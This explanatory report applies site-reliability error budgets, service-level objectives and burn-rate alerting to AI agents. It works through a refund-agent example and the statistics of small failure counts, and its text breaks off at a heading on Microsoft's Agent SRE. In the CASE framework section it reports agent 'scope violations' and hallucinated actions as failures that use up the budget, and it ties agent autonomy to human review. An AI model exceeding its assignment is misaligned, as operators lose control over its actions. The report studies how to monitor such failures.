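# Error budgets from site reliability engineering applied to AI agent failures

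## How service-level objectives, nines and error budgets work

An error budget is the amount of failure that the operators of a computer service allow it over a set period. The operators choose a reliability target below 100%, for example that 99.9% of requests in a month succeed. The other 0.1% is the budget. They can use it on anything that puts reliability at risk, which in practice is mostly releasing new versions of the software. Once failures have used up the budget, the operators stop releases until the service has recovered.

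The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline Google developed to run its live services using software engineering methods. Other companies have since adopted it. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) explained the idea to readers outside Google, and *The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) added worked examples. A second edition of the first book (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) came out in October 2026. The core has held up, at least inside Google, where a company white paper, *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), still describes objectives and error budgets as the industry standard.

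Some engineers now propose using error budgets for AI agents too. Agents built on language models still fail some of the time, so a company that deploys one has to decide how much failure it can accept. But error budgets depend on failures being visible when they happen and about equally harmful, which is mostly true of web services. An agent that promptly pays a refund to the wrong customer leaves no error in the logs, and the loss could be almost any size.

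### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of how well a service is doing. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the 2016 book, defines the term broadly, to include response times, error rates and the number of requests handled per second. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, in the later workbook, recommends a stricter form, the ratio of good events to all events. In an example from O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack*, 59,982 of 60,000 page loads are good, so the indicator is 99.97%. This ratio always falls between 0% and 100%, so a team can set a percentage target for any indicator built this way and use the same alerts and reports for all of them.

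The hard part is deciding what "good" means and where to measure it. Suppose a team cares about the share of home-page requests that load in under 100 milliseconds. It can read the times from the server's log, but the log omits requests that never reached the server. It can instead put measuring code in the page itself, which comes closer to what users experience, but then it has to build a separate system to collect the results and keep it reliable. The two methods can give different numbers for the same service on the same day.

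A service-level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a stated window, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. Google recommends that it be owned by one person with the power to trade speed of development against reliability. In a small company that may be the chief technology officer, and in a larger one it is usually the product manager. Google's first book warns against basing the target on current performance, since a team may lock itself into a level that it can only hold by heroic effort. The later workbook accepts current performance as a fair starting point when there is nothing else to go on, and in its example an interface with a measured success rate of 97.123% gets an objective of 97%.

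A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with customers that attaches a penalty to missing a stated level of service. People often confuse it with a service-level objective (SLO). Google's test is to ask what happens if the service misses the target; if there is no explicit consequence, the target is an SLO. Companies normally promise less in the contract than they aim for internally. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, pair a contractual 99.9% with an internal 99.95%, so that the team has some warning before a penalty applies. In another of their examples, a customer pays $10,000 a month for a search service and gets $2,000 back if availability drops below 99%, or $5,000 if it drops below 80%.

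When money is at stake, someone has to decide which failures count. Ross and Rensin imagine a service with three large customers, each with a quota of a million queries a day. One customer ships a faulty app that sends two million a day for two days, and the service rejects the surplus. Over 30 days it logs about 90 million good responses and two million errors, a success rate of 97.8%. Ross and Rensin would probably exclude those errors because the customer caused them. They then imagine an engineer at the provider uploading an empty quota file before going home. The service rejects 1.5 million of the month's 90 million queries, for a success rate of 98.3%, and they say excluding these errors would be "a moral failure". The log shows the same "out of quota" response in both cases, so deciding which errors to count requires knowing what caused them.

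### Nines, and two ways of counting them

Engineers describe high success rates by counting the leading nines. A service at 99% has two nines, one at 99.999% has five, and 99.95% is called "three and a half nines". Each additional nine cuts the allowed failures by a factor of ten. The downtime figures here come from Google's *Availability Table*; the last column applies the same percentages to requests.

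| Target | Downtime per year | Per 30-day month | Per week | Per day | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 days | 3 days | 16.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 100,000 |
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | 1.68 hours | 14.4 minutes | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 1.44 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.95% | 4.38 hours | 21.6 minutes | 5.04 minutes | 43.2 seconds | 500 |
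| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes | 60.5 seconds | 8.64 seconds | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 25.9 seconds | 6.05 seconds | 0.87 seconds | 10 |

The downtime columns use the traditional, time-based definition of availability, which is uptime divided by total time. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a service with a target of 99.99% can be down for 0.01% of that time, or 52.56 minutes, and still meet the target.

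Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company stopped measuring availability by uptime for most purposes. Its services run in many places, and it isolates faults so that a breakdown in one region leaves the others working. Some part of a service is nearly always up, so "up" and "down" describe the whole poorly. Google instead defines availability as the number of successful requests divided by the number of all requests. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a daily target of 99.99% can return up to 250 errors and still meet the target.

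Time-based and request-based availability can give different results for the same outage. An hour of complete downtime in a year breaks a time-based target of 99.99%, which allows only 52.56 minutes. If the outage happens at night, when traffic is half its average, it affects only about 0.006% of the year's requests, so a request-based target of 99.99% is still met. Counting requests also works for systems that don't have users waiting for a response. For a job that copies customer records from one database to another, Google counts the records processed successfully, even though the job runs only occasionally and has no meaningful uptime.

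One drawback of request counts is that they treat all requests alike. Google acknowledges that failing a new user's sign-up is different from failing a background check for new email, but accepts the average as a reasonable approximation. Availability also does not measure whether the answer was right. Google says every system should track correctness, but usually does not hold the SRE team responsible for it.

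### Why the target stays below 100%

Treynor Sloss (2017) writes in *Tenets of SRE* that "100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything". One reason is that users would not notice the difference between 100% and slightly less. Their access to a web service depends on a laptop, a home network, an internet provider and the power grid, which together fail far more often than a good data centre does. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service's error rate is well below that level, users can't distinguish its errors from the other failures they already tolerate.

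Each step up in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, in spare machines and in the time of engineers who could have built something else. According to Treynor Sloss, roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. A team that insisted on perfect reliability would therefore have to stop updating its software, and its customers would eventually leave for something better.

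He names two exceptions, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. He does not say what sets them apart, but in both a single failure can kill someone. The comparison with background noise has a related limit, because users won't mistake a wrong payment for a bad connection. The comparison fits a page that fails to load, since the user can't tell whether the server or the home network was at fault, and reloading the page often helps.

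For services that earn money per request, Google calculates whether a higher availability target is worth its cost. If a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09 percentage points, which is worth $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900. The extra nine is therefore worth adding only if it costs less than $900. This assumes that a failed request loses its own revenue and does no other damage.

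A service can therefore be too reliable. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A service with an objective of 99.99% should beat it, but only slightly, because a large surplus means the team could have shipped more features or spent less. A large surplus is also a problem because people who build on the service rely on the reliability they actually get, whatever the stated objective.

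Programs on many machines use Chubby, Google's internal lock service, to agree on which of them may touch a shared resource. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it, and when it did fail, their products went down too. In any quarter when real failures had not used up the error budget, the SRE team deliberately took the global service down so that teams with a careless dependency would find out early. Ross and Rensin describe a similar exercise for a set of test servers that engineers had begun to use for real work. Every quarter, the owners send out a warning, block nearly all traffic for several hours, and then help the affected teams move elsewhere.

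### The budget as a control loop

Google introduced error budgets to resolve a conflict between its product developers and its SRE team. Managers judge developers largely on how quickly they ship and the SRE team on reliability, so developers have a reason to push new code as fast as they can and the SRE team has a reason to resist. Developers also know more about the effort that goes into their code, while the SRE team knows more about the state of the live system. As a result, they argue about how much testing is enough, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a small share of the traffic first. Google observes that teams usually reach an informal balance, but that nobody can show it is a good one, since it may only reflect who negotiates better.

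With a budget, the argument turns into a procedure:

1. Product management sets the objective, typically for a quarter.
2. The monitoring system measures what the service actually achieved. Google treats it as a neutral third party between the two teams.
3. The gap between the measured level and the objective is the budget that remains.
4. While some budget remains, developers can release new versions. When none remains, releases halt, and engineers put their time into testing and into making the system more resilient.

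Google gives the example of a service that aims to serve 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter, which leaves an error budget of 0.001% of queries. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail uses 20% of that budget. In the workbook's example, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 3,000 errors, and a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

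Google says this arrangement leads developers to police themselves. When the budget is nearly gone, they ask for more testing because another outage would delay their own launch. Google bases this on experience and gives no figures. It adds that the arrangement works only if the SRE team has the authority to stop a launch. Failures that neither team caused, such as a network outage, also use up the budget, because Google holds that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up. A team that keeps running out of budget can also loosen the objective, accepting a less reliable product in exchange for faster change.

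Google's own advice differs somewhat on how strictly to apply the halt. The crudest version stops all releases when the budget reaches zero, but Google also mentions slowing releases down, or rolling them back, as the budget gets low. Google Cloud (2018) considers a major outage that uses up a month's budget in one day. A strict rule would then freeze releases for an entire month, which the company concedes may not be acceptable in practice. It asks for at least a drastic slowdown, so that engineers have time to fix the causes. It also suggests building up a buffer of 20% of the budget, so that a small unexpected failure does little harm.

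The length of the freeze depends on the window. Google recommends a rolling window of four weeks for general use. A rolling window covers the period up to today, which matches users' experience better because an outage on the last day of March still annoys them on the first of April. Using whole weeks keeps the number of weekends constant. Calendar quarters fit business planning better, but in the middle of a quarter the team has to guess the size of the budget because it doesn't know how many requests are still to come. Within any window, teams also watch the burn rate, which is how fast failures are using up the budget compared with the rate the objective allows.

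Budgets also help a team choose what to fix. In one of the workbook's examples, a service has a budget of 109,897 errors over four weeks. A bad release causes 14,066 errors (13% of the budget) before engineers can undo it, and the failure of a database server causes 72,000 (65%). But the company has had only one such server failure in five years, and it has two or three bad releases every year. On average, bad releases use at least twice as much of the budget as server failures, so the money should go into safer releases.

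### A sample error-budget policy

An error budget needs a written agreement on what happens when it runs low or out, which Google calls an error-budget policy. Three parties must agree to it. Product managers accept that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineering time, developers agree to reduce risk when the budget is gone, and operators confirm that they can maintain the objective without burning out. If any of them refuses, Google takes this as a sign that the objective is wrong and has everyone revise it.

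*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) covers an imaginary mobile game whose developers release new server code every day and new apps every week. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, for which everyone drops other work.

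The team must also hold a postmortem, a written inquiry into what went wrong, when a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. The postmortem must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. When one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a top-priority item on its plan for the following quarter. If people disagree about the calculation or about what to do, the chief technology officer decides. The freeze gives the team permission to work only on reliability when the data show a need for it, and Thurgood insists that none of these measures is a punishment.

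When the budget is overspent, the engineers' next work depends on the cause. They must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake was to blame, or if the postmortem reveals a way to make the game less dependent on another system. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, a service belonging to another team that has already frozen its own releases, or traffic that the objective was never meant to cover, such as load tests.

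Thurgood also provides for mistakes in counting errors. If the budget included errors that affected no users, the team may keep working on features. If monitoring missed errors that would have broken the objective, the team must work on reliability anyway. Such mistakes are a minor issue for a web service, because the server records most failures, but they could be the main difficulty for an agent, because somebody has to judge whether each result was right.

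The specimen policy has no separate rule for failures that do unusual harm, although Google recognises that they need different treatment. It gives the example of an application that stores people's contacts, where one fault sometimes stops profile pictures from appearing and another shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The two faults might produce the same number of errors. Google would fix the pictures promptly and leave the service running, but it thinks taking the whole service down would be appropriate for the leaked contacts, however much budget is left. The workbook's partial remedy is to set separate objectives for different groups of requests, for instance 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for free ones, but this groups requests by who sent them rather than by how much harm a failure could do.

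### Agents and runs

In this report, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, instructs the payment system and writes a reply. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final result. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's own operations agents from 0 to 4 by how much they do unsupervised. At level 2, the agent can carry out a change only after a human has approved it, while at level 3 it acts alone within well-defined limits. Google already considers the state of the error budget when it assesses the risk of an action that an agent proposes. The refund agent works alone and handles 1,000 requests a month, and the shop wants 99% of them handled correctly. The events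 are now runs, a good event is a run that ended with the right refund or the right refusal, and the budget is ten wrong runs a month.

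## The arithmetic of an error budget at high and low volume

The shop has a budget of ten wrong runs a month for its refund agent. Partway through the month, it needs to know whether the agent is likely to exceed that budget. If the agent does exceed it, the shop then needs to know whether the agent got worse. Google has a method for predicting an overspend, but it was designed for services with heavy traffic and mostly doesn't work at 1,000 runs a month. At that volume, much of the variation in the monthly number of wrong runs is due to chance. The arithmetic in this section assumes that someone checks every run and always judges it correctly.

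### Burn rates and alerts

A service with a burn rate of 1 has exactly the error rate that its objective allows, so its budget lasts until the end of the window. If the objective is 99.9% over 30 days, an error rate of 0.2% is a burn rate of 2 and empties the budget in 15 days. An error rate of 1% empties it in three days. A total outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and empties it in 43 minutes.

Engineers want an alert when a service has spent a significant share of its budget in a short time. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, another chapter of the workbook, turns that share into a burn rate:

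burn rate = share of budget spent × objective's window ÷ alert window

A 30-day window has 720 hours, so spending 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. Spending 5% in six hours gives 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6, and spending 10% in three days gives 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1. Google recommends these three thresholds as a starting point. The first two alerts page an engineer immediately, and the third opens a ticket for the next working day. Each alert fires when the error rate reaches the burn rate multiplied by the allowed error rate.

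| Budget spent | Alert window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate at 99.9% | Error rate at 99% | Error rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 14.4% | 144% |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The thresholds depend on the length of the objective's window. For a 28-day window, which has 672 hours, Google's *How to alert on SLOs* calculates a threshold of 13.44 for the one-hour alert. It mistakenly sets the six-hour threshold at 6.72 instead of the 5.6 that the formula gives, so the alert doesn't fire until the service has spent 6% of the budget.

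Google uses several thresholds because simpler rules alert too often or miss serious problems. An alert that fires whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective, since ten minutes at that rate spends only 0.02% of the monthly budget. A single alert that fires at a burn rate of 36 (5% of the budget in one hour) misses a steady burn rate of 35, which uses up the whole budget in 20.5 hours.

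It also pairs each long window with a short one, a twelfth as long, and fires the alert only when the error rate is over the threshold in both. The long window shows that there have been enough errors to matter, and the short window shows that they are still happening. In Google's example, a service returns 15% errors for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses the threshold immediately, and the alert fires about five minutes later, when the one-hour average crosses it too. After the errors stop, the one-hour average stays above the threshold for another hour, but the alert stops within five minutes because the five-minute average falls back below it.

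### Where the alerts break down

No service can fail more than 100% of its requests, so the burn rate cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − objective). This ceiling is 1,000 at an objective of 99.9%, 100 at 99%, and only 10 at 90%. With a 90% objective, an hour of total outage uses 1.4% of the monthly budget, so the alert for 2% in one hour can never fire. Stark's *Error Budget Is All You Need* shows that this alert, which requires a burn rate of 14.4, can fire only if 14.4 × (1 − objective) is at most 100%, which means an objective of at least 100% − 100% ÷ 14.4, or about 93.06%. By the same reasoning, the six-hour alert needs an objective of at least 83.3%. Slightly above the cut-off, the one-hour alert can fire, but only during a near-total breakdown. *How to alert on SLOs* reports a test with an objective of 95%, in which 67.2% of requests had to fail to trigger the alert within the hour.

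Web services normally have availability objectives far above 93%, but agents may not be reliable enough for objectives that high. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business systems, where a typical task was to renew an expired login and fetch a figure. On single tasks, the models succeeded 92.9% of the time on average, and 18 of the 19 scored between 88% and 97%. On chains of 20 connected tasks, the average fell to 74%, excluding chains that no model passed. A team that set an objective of 74% would have a maximum burn rate of 3.8, so neither of Google's paging alerts could fire.

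Stark proposes counting failures instead of measuring their rate. For a service with a million requests a month and an objective of 90%, the budget is 100,000 failures, and 2% of it is 2,000. The alert fires when there are 2,000 failures in an hour and 167 in the last five minutes. Counting removes the 93% limit and also helps when traffic varies. A handful of errors on a quiet night can push the error rate over the threshold while using almost none of the budget, and failures on a busy afternoon can use 2% of it at an error rate that looks harmless.

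Counting does not rescue a service with very little traffic. Google's example receives 10 requests an hour, or 7,200 in 30 days, and has an objective of 99.9%. Its budget is 7.2 failures, so a single failure spends 13.9% of it. The error rate for that hour is 10%, a burn rate of 100, and an engineer gets a page. (The chapter prints 1,000, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The refund agent is quieter still, with about 1.4 runs an hour. One wrong refund uses 10% of its budget, enough to meet all three of Google's conditions. Stark's version also fires on every failure, because 2% of the budget is only a fifth of a failure. The five-minute window contains no runs about eight times in nine. In effect, the alert rules mean that someone looks at every failure, which is feasible at ten a month. Google accepts that this can make sense where each request is valuable and nobody retries it, but points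 out that the alert then comes too late.

Very high objectives cause a different problem. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems have collected the data. Google suggests trying each change on 1% of users first, so that a change that fails completely takes 43 minutes to use up the budget. But 1% of the refund agent's traffic is only ten runs a month, so a new version that got one refund in ten wrong would have about a 35% chance of getting through a month-long trial without an error.

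### How much ten failures can show

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% averages ten failures a month over 1,000 runs, but the count varies from month to month. If runs fail independently, the count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 3.1. The agent therefore exceeds ten failures in about 42% of months, even though its failure rate hasn't changed. An agent with a 2% failure rate averages 20 failures and stays within ten in only about 1% of months.

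| Runs per month | Failures allowed at 99% | Agent on target overspends | Agent twice as bad stays within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 39% | 36% |
| 200 | 2 | 32% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 42% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 47% | almost never |

At 1,000 runs a month, the budget is good at catching a doubled failure rate, but a strict policy would also halt changes in five months of the year for an agent that was exactly on target. At 200 runs, it would still halt changes to that agent in about a third of months, and it would miss a doubled failure rate about a quarter of the time. At 50 runs, the budget is little better than a coin toss at telling the two failure rates apart.

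More traffic reduces the margin by which an agent has to beat its target, though it does not eliminate false alarms for an agent exactly on target. With a 99% target, an agent with 1,000 runs a month needs a true success rate of about 99.4% to keep the chance of overspending its budget below 5%, while an agent with 100,000 runs needs only 99.05%. Google's advice to beat an objective only slightly therefore suits a large service much better than a small one.

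A longer window also helps. If the shop with 200 runs a month judges its agent by the quarter, it has 600 runs and a budget of six failures. A doubled failure rate then goes undetected only about 4% of the time, but customers may keep getting wrong refunds for three months before the shop can be reasonably sure that something has changed.

Higher targets take far more runs to verify. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is roughly 3 ÷ p. This is the basis of the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of a 99.9% success rate therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, which is three months of the refund agent's work, or 15 months at 200 runs a month. A claim of 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one run fails, the requirement for 99.9% rises to about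 4,700 runs.

Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, because readers may mistake the upper limit for an estimate. Two hundred clean runs support a success rate of at least 98.5%, though the agent may be much better. When an agent's model or prompt changes, its earlier clean runs describe the old version, so an agent that changes every month may never collect 3,000 runs of its current version.

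### Budgets per step and per run

An objective of 99.9% is stricter for a run than for a step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90.5% of the time. The refund agent takes about five steps, from reading the message to writing a reply. At 99% per step, it would get 95.1% of runs right, which leaves 49 wrong runs a month against a budget of ten. To get 99% of runs right, it needs about 99.8% per step.

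*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, under the same formula, a slight gain in accuracy greatly extends the length of task an agent can finish once its steps are already very reliable. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 90% chance of completing 105 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.95% extends that to 211 steps. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally accurate, but the paper finds that real models do not keep a constant accuracy and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

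Other tests also show that steps are not independent. Wan and colleagues measured an average success rate of 94.9% for GPT-5.5 on single tasks. If tasks were independent, its success rate on a chain of 20 would be 35%, but it was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that at least some models could pass, the expected rate if tasks were independent was 41% and the actual rate was 74%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which counts only a chain's final task and the earlier results that later tasks need. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given system usually succeeds at the later ones too.

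*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found similar clustering in tasks where an agent receives conflicting reports from other agents and must establish the facts. Each of the 600 tasks had several required checks. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks. If failures were independent, it would have passed every check on 13.8% of tasks, but it did so on 28.7%. All 15 models passed every check more often than independence would predict. Hard tasks explain part of this, since they cause many checks to fail at once. But several of the strongest models showed the clustering on easier tasks too, and Lai and colleagues conclude that agents tend to misunderstand a whole task rather than get one detail wrong.

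An early mistake can spoil everything after it. In 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the typical fault entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that steps fail independently as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It predicts that most runs will either go well or derail badly.

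For an error budget, this favours counting whole runs. A team that measured step errors and converted them with the formula could expect 49 wrong runs and get 25, because the errors were concentrated in the same runs. The steps in 1,000 five-step runs aren't 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, but step counts are still useful for finding where a run went wrong.

### When failures arrive together

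Clustering of failures within a run makes the simple formula too pessimistic, but failures can also cluster across runs, which makes the monthly figures less trustworthy. All 1,000 refund runs use the same model, prompt and payment system. Suppose 3% of customers paid in a foreign currency, and an update causes the agent to misread every such order. The shop gets 30 wrong refunds that month, three times its budget, from one fault. If that happens every third month and the agent makes no other errors, it still gets 99% of refunds right over the year.

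The usual model lets the failure rate vary from month to month, which gives a beta-binomial distribution. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), which uses it for counts of severe illness, gives the variance as nM(1 − M)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of runs, M is the average failure rate, and ρ is the correlation between any two runs in the same month. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary binomial variance. With 1,000 runs, a correlation of just 0.01 multiplies that variance by 11. For the refund agent, that correlation corresponds to a monthly failure rate that averages 1% and typically differs from that average by about one percentage point.

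| 1,000 runs, ten failures allowed | Independent runs | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of monthly failures, agent on target | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| Agent on target exceeds 10 failures | 42% | 35% |
| Agent on target exceeds 20 failures | 0.2% | 14% |
| Agent twice as bad stays within 10 | 1% | 30% |

The on-target agent overspends slightly less often, but by much more when it does. The more important change is in the last row, where a doubled failure rate now goes unnoticed in nearly a third of months. If runs were independent, a month's count would almost always reveal it. The count still correctly measures that month's failures, but it is now a poor predictor of the next month's. For estimating the long-run rate, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

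The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, but tests of agents give good reason to doubt that the true value is zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation in results, depending on the model and the difficulty level. So an agent tends to fail on the same questions each time, and a shop whose customers keep sending the same kind of request will see the same failure again. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined 142 failures from a 500-task run and found that 81% resembled at least one later failure and 12% at least twenty. It measured resemblance with a text-similarity score, which may also pick up failures that only look alike.

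Different models can also fail in the same place. Wan and colleagues found 169 failed runs on their longest chains in which the agent did the work correctly but delivered an answer the grader rejected. Two of the nine simulated systems accounted for 167 of these runs.

Although clustering causes problems for error budgets, it can make a release freeze more useful. If 30 foreign-currency refunds go wrong together, engineers have one cause to find and very possibly a recent change to undo, which is the situation a freeze was designed for. A freeze gives them nothing to fix if the budget runs out through independent bad luck. The shop can get most of the benefit by sorting its failures by cause before it decides whether to stop releases.

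### Google's remedies for low traffic

For a service with little traffic, Google recommends generating artificial requests, pooling several small services, making a single failure less harmful (by retrying, for instance), or lowering the target. It usually combines these methods.

Artificial requests suit agents quite well. The shop can write refund cases with known answers and run them against a copy of the payment system, so that no money moves. Google warns that such requests cover only a fraction of what users ask for, and that their successes can hide real failures. For example, if the agent gets 20 of 1,000 real runs wrong and all of 9,000 artificial ones right, the combined success rate is 99.8%, which meets an objective of 99% even though the success rate on real runs is only 98%. The shop should therefore count real and artificial runs separately.

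The shop should also write many different test cases instead of repeating a few. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when results vary much more between questions than between repeated attempts at the same question, trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten questions 40 times each. Even a large, varied set will lack the unusual requests that nobody at the shop thought of.

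Pooling means adding up the runs of several agents, such as those that handle refunds, address changes and delivery queries. Google advises pooling services that share a point of failure, such as a database, so that a fault in it shows up across the group. Agents that share a model also share a point of failure, so pooling them should reveal a bad model update sooner. Pooling adds much less to what the shop knows about long-run reliability. If the correlation of 0.01 holds across five such agents, their 5,000 runs give about as much information as 98 independent runs, compared with 91 for the refund agent alone. Using different models would help somewhat, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from different developers also share errors, and that the more accurate ones share more.

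A pool can also hide a bad agent. Five agents with 1,000 runs each have a joint budget of 50 failures. If the refund agent fails 30 times and the other four fail four times each, the total of 46 is within budget, although the refund agent has used three times its own share. In a pool, a misdirected payment also counts the same as a late delivery update.

Of the remedies, retries transfer worst. Nothing prompts a second attempt after a wrong refund, and a second attempt might pay the customer twice. Wan and colleagues make the same point about any agent that acts on live systems. Their data also suggest that retrying would achieve little for the best models. If attempts were independent, a model that passes 88% of tasks on one attempt would pass the same task five times in a row only 53% of the time. But for the strongest models, the share of tasks passed on all five attempts was only 1.8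 to 3.8 points below the single-attempt rate. They mostly failed the same tasks again, partly because 18 of the 467 tasks were not passed by any model. For GPT-5.4-mini, one of the small models, the gap was 26.3 points, so it had more to gain from retrying.

Programs written by language models show the same repetition. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 254 programs had the same timeout fault and that four models produced 209 of them.

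*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlation when several agents attempt the same task. With correlation ρ between their errors, the combined failure rate is at most (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent agents, plus ρ times the rate for a single agent. Suppose the refund agent made two attempts and always chose the better one. With independent errors, its failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula allows up to 0.505%, or about five wrong refunds a month instead of ten. For eleven agents, each with a 5% error rate, the formula allows a combined failure rate of 4.95% at a correlation of 0.99. The paper therefore can't be right to claim that these agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million.

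Google also suggests fallback paths, which save a failed request and complete it later. The nearest equivalents for the refund agent are to hold each payment for a day or to pass doubtful cases to a person. Either would reduce the harm from a wrong run if somebody noticed the mistake in time.

Lowering the target is the simplest way to stop the false alarms. With a target of 98%, the shop allows 20 failures a month, and an agent with a true failure rate of 1% almost never exceeds that. But an agent that fails twice as often now meets the target too, so the shop is accepting ten more wrong refunds a month. Google stresses that lowering the target is a product decision as well as an alerting one. If the target drops below 93%, the fastest alert can no longer fire.

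## Proposed error budgets for AI agents

If the shop budgets for ten wrong runs a month, it must still decide which mistakes count towards the ten and what to do after the tenth. Researchers and software companies have published several answers since late 2025. Those that set a budget mostly keep Google's idea of a tolerated share of failures, but they count different things against it. Some respond by halting releases and, unlike Google's version, also by limiting what the agent may do without a person's approval.

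### The CASE framework

The most formal version comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*. They argue that companies have to control agents at four levels, and that each level already has a science suited to it: control theory for a single agent, complex adaptive systems theory for groups of agents that affect one another, cybernetics for the people who supervise agents, and site reliability engineering for a whole fleet. The error budget belongs to the fleet level. Its size is

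B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

Ordinary technical failures use up this budget, and so do four other kinds of event: hallucinated actions, in which an agent acts on something it made up; scope violations, in which it goes beyond its assignment; breaches of company policy; and cost overruns. A second equation ties the agents' autonomy a at time t to the budget they have left:

a(t) = g(B remaining at t)

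The function g never decreases, so having more budget left never reduces an agent's autonomy. While plenty of budget remains, the company lets its agents do more on their own. As the budget runs down, the company moves decisions back to human review, and once the budget is gone, it stops extending the agents' autonomy.

Telukunta and colleagues don't specify the function g, and they give no thresholds or scale for measuring autonomy. Even a constant function would satisfy the equation, so a company that adopts the rule has to write the actual policy itself.

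An error budget also has to specify whether a "decision" means a whole run or a single step. A 99% target allows 1% of runs to fail if it applies to whole runs, but up to 5% if it applies to each of the refund agent's five steps.

Another weakness of the single total is that a run that costs two dollars in model fees instead of 50 cents uses as much of the budget as a refund paid to a stranger. Telukunta and colleagues suggest a dashboard that breaks down budget use by type of violation. A manager could then see the difference, but the autonomy rule still depends on the total.

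The paper supports the framework with three studies of public material. The first used language models and fixed rules to identify which of the four levels should have stopped each of 62 documented agent failures from between 2023 and July 2026. In 52 cases the earliest such level was the single agent, but 51 of the 62 failures involved more than one level. The second study examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents. Nine offered full coverage at the fleet level, and none did for groups of interacting agents. The third scored 35 publicly described deployments for maturity, and all 35 landed in the lowest band because none showed any control over how agents affect one another.

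None of these studies tests the budget rule. A test would compare agents whose autonomy follows their budget with similar agents whose autonomy is fixed, and see which did less damage for the same amount of work. The third study comes closest, since budget-controlled autonomy is one of ten practices that count towards a deployment's fleet-level score. But the published scores are for whole levels, so they don't show how many of the 35 companies used that practice. Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run every mechanism they propose, at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, but the lessons they report from that work concern other parts of the framework, and they give no figures for the budget.

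### Microsoft's Agent SRE

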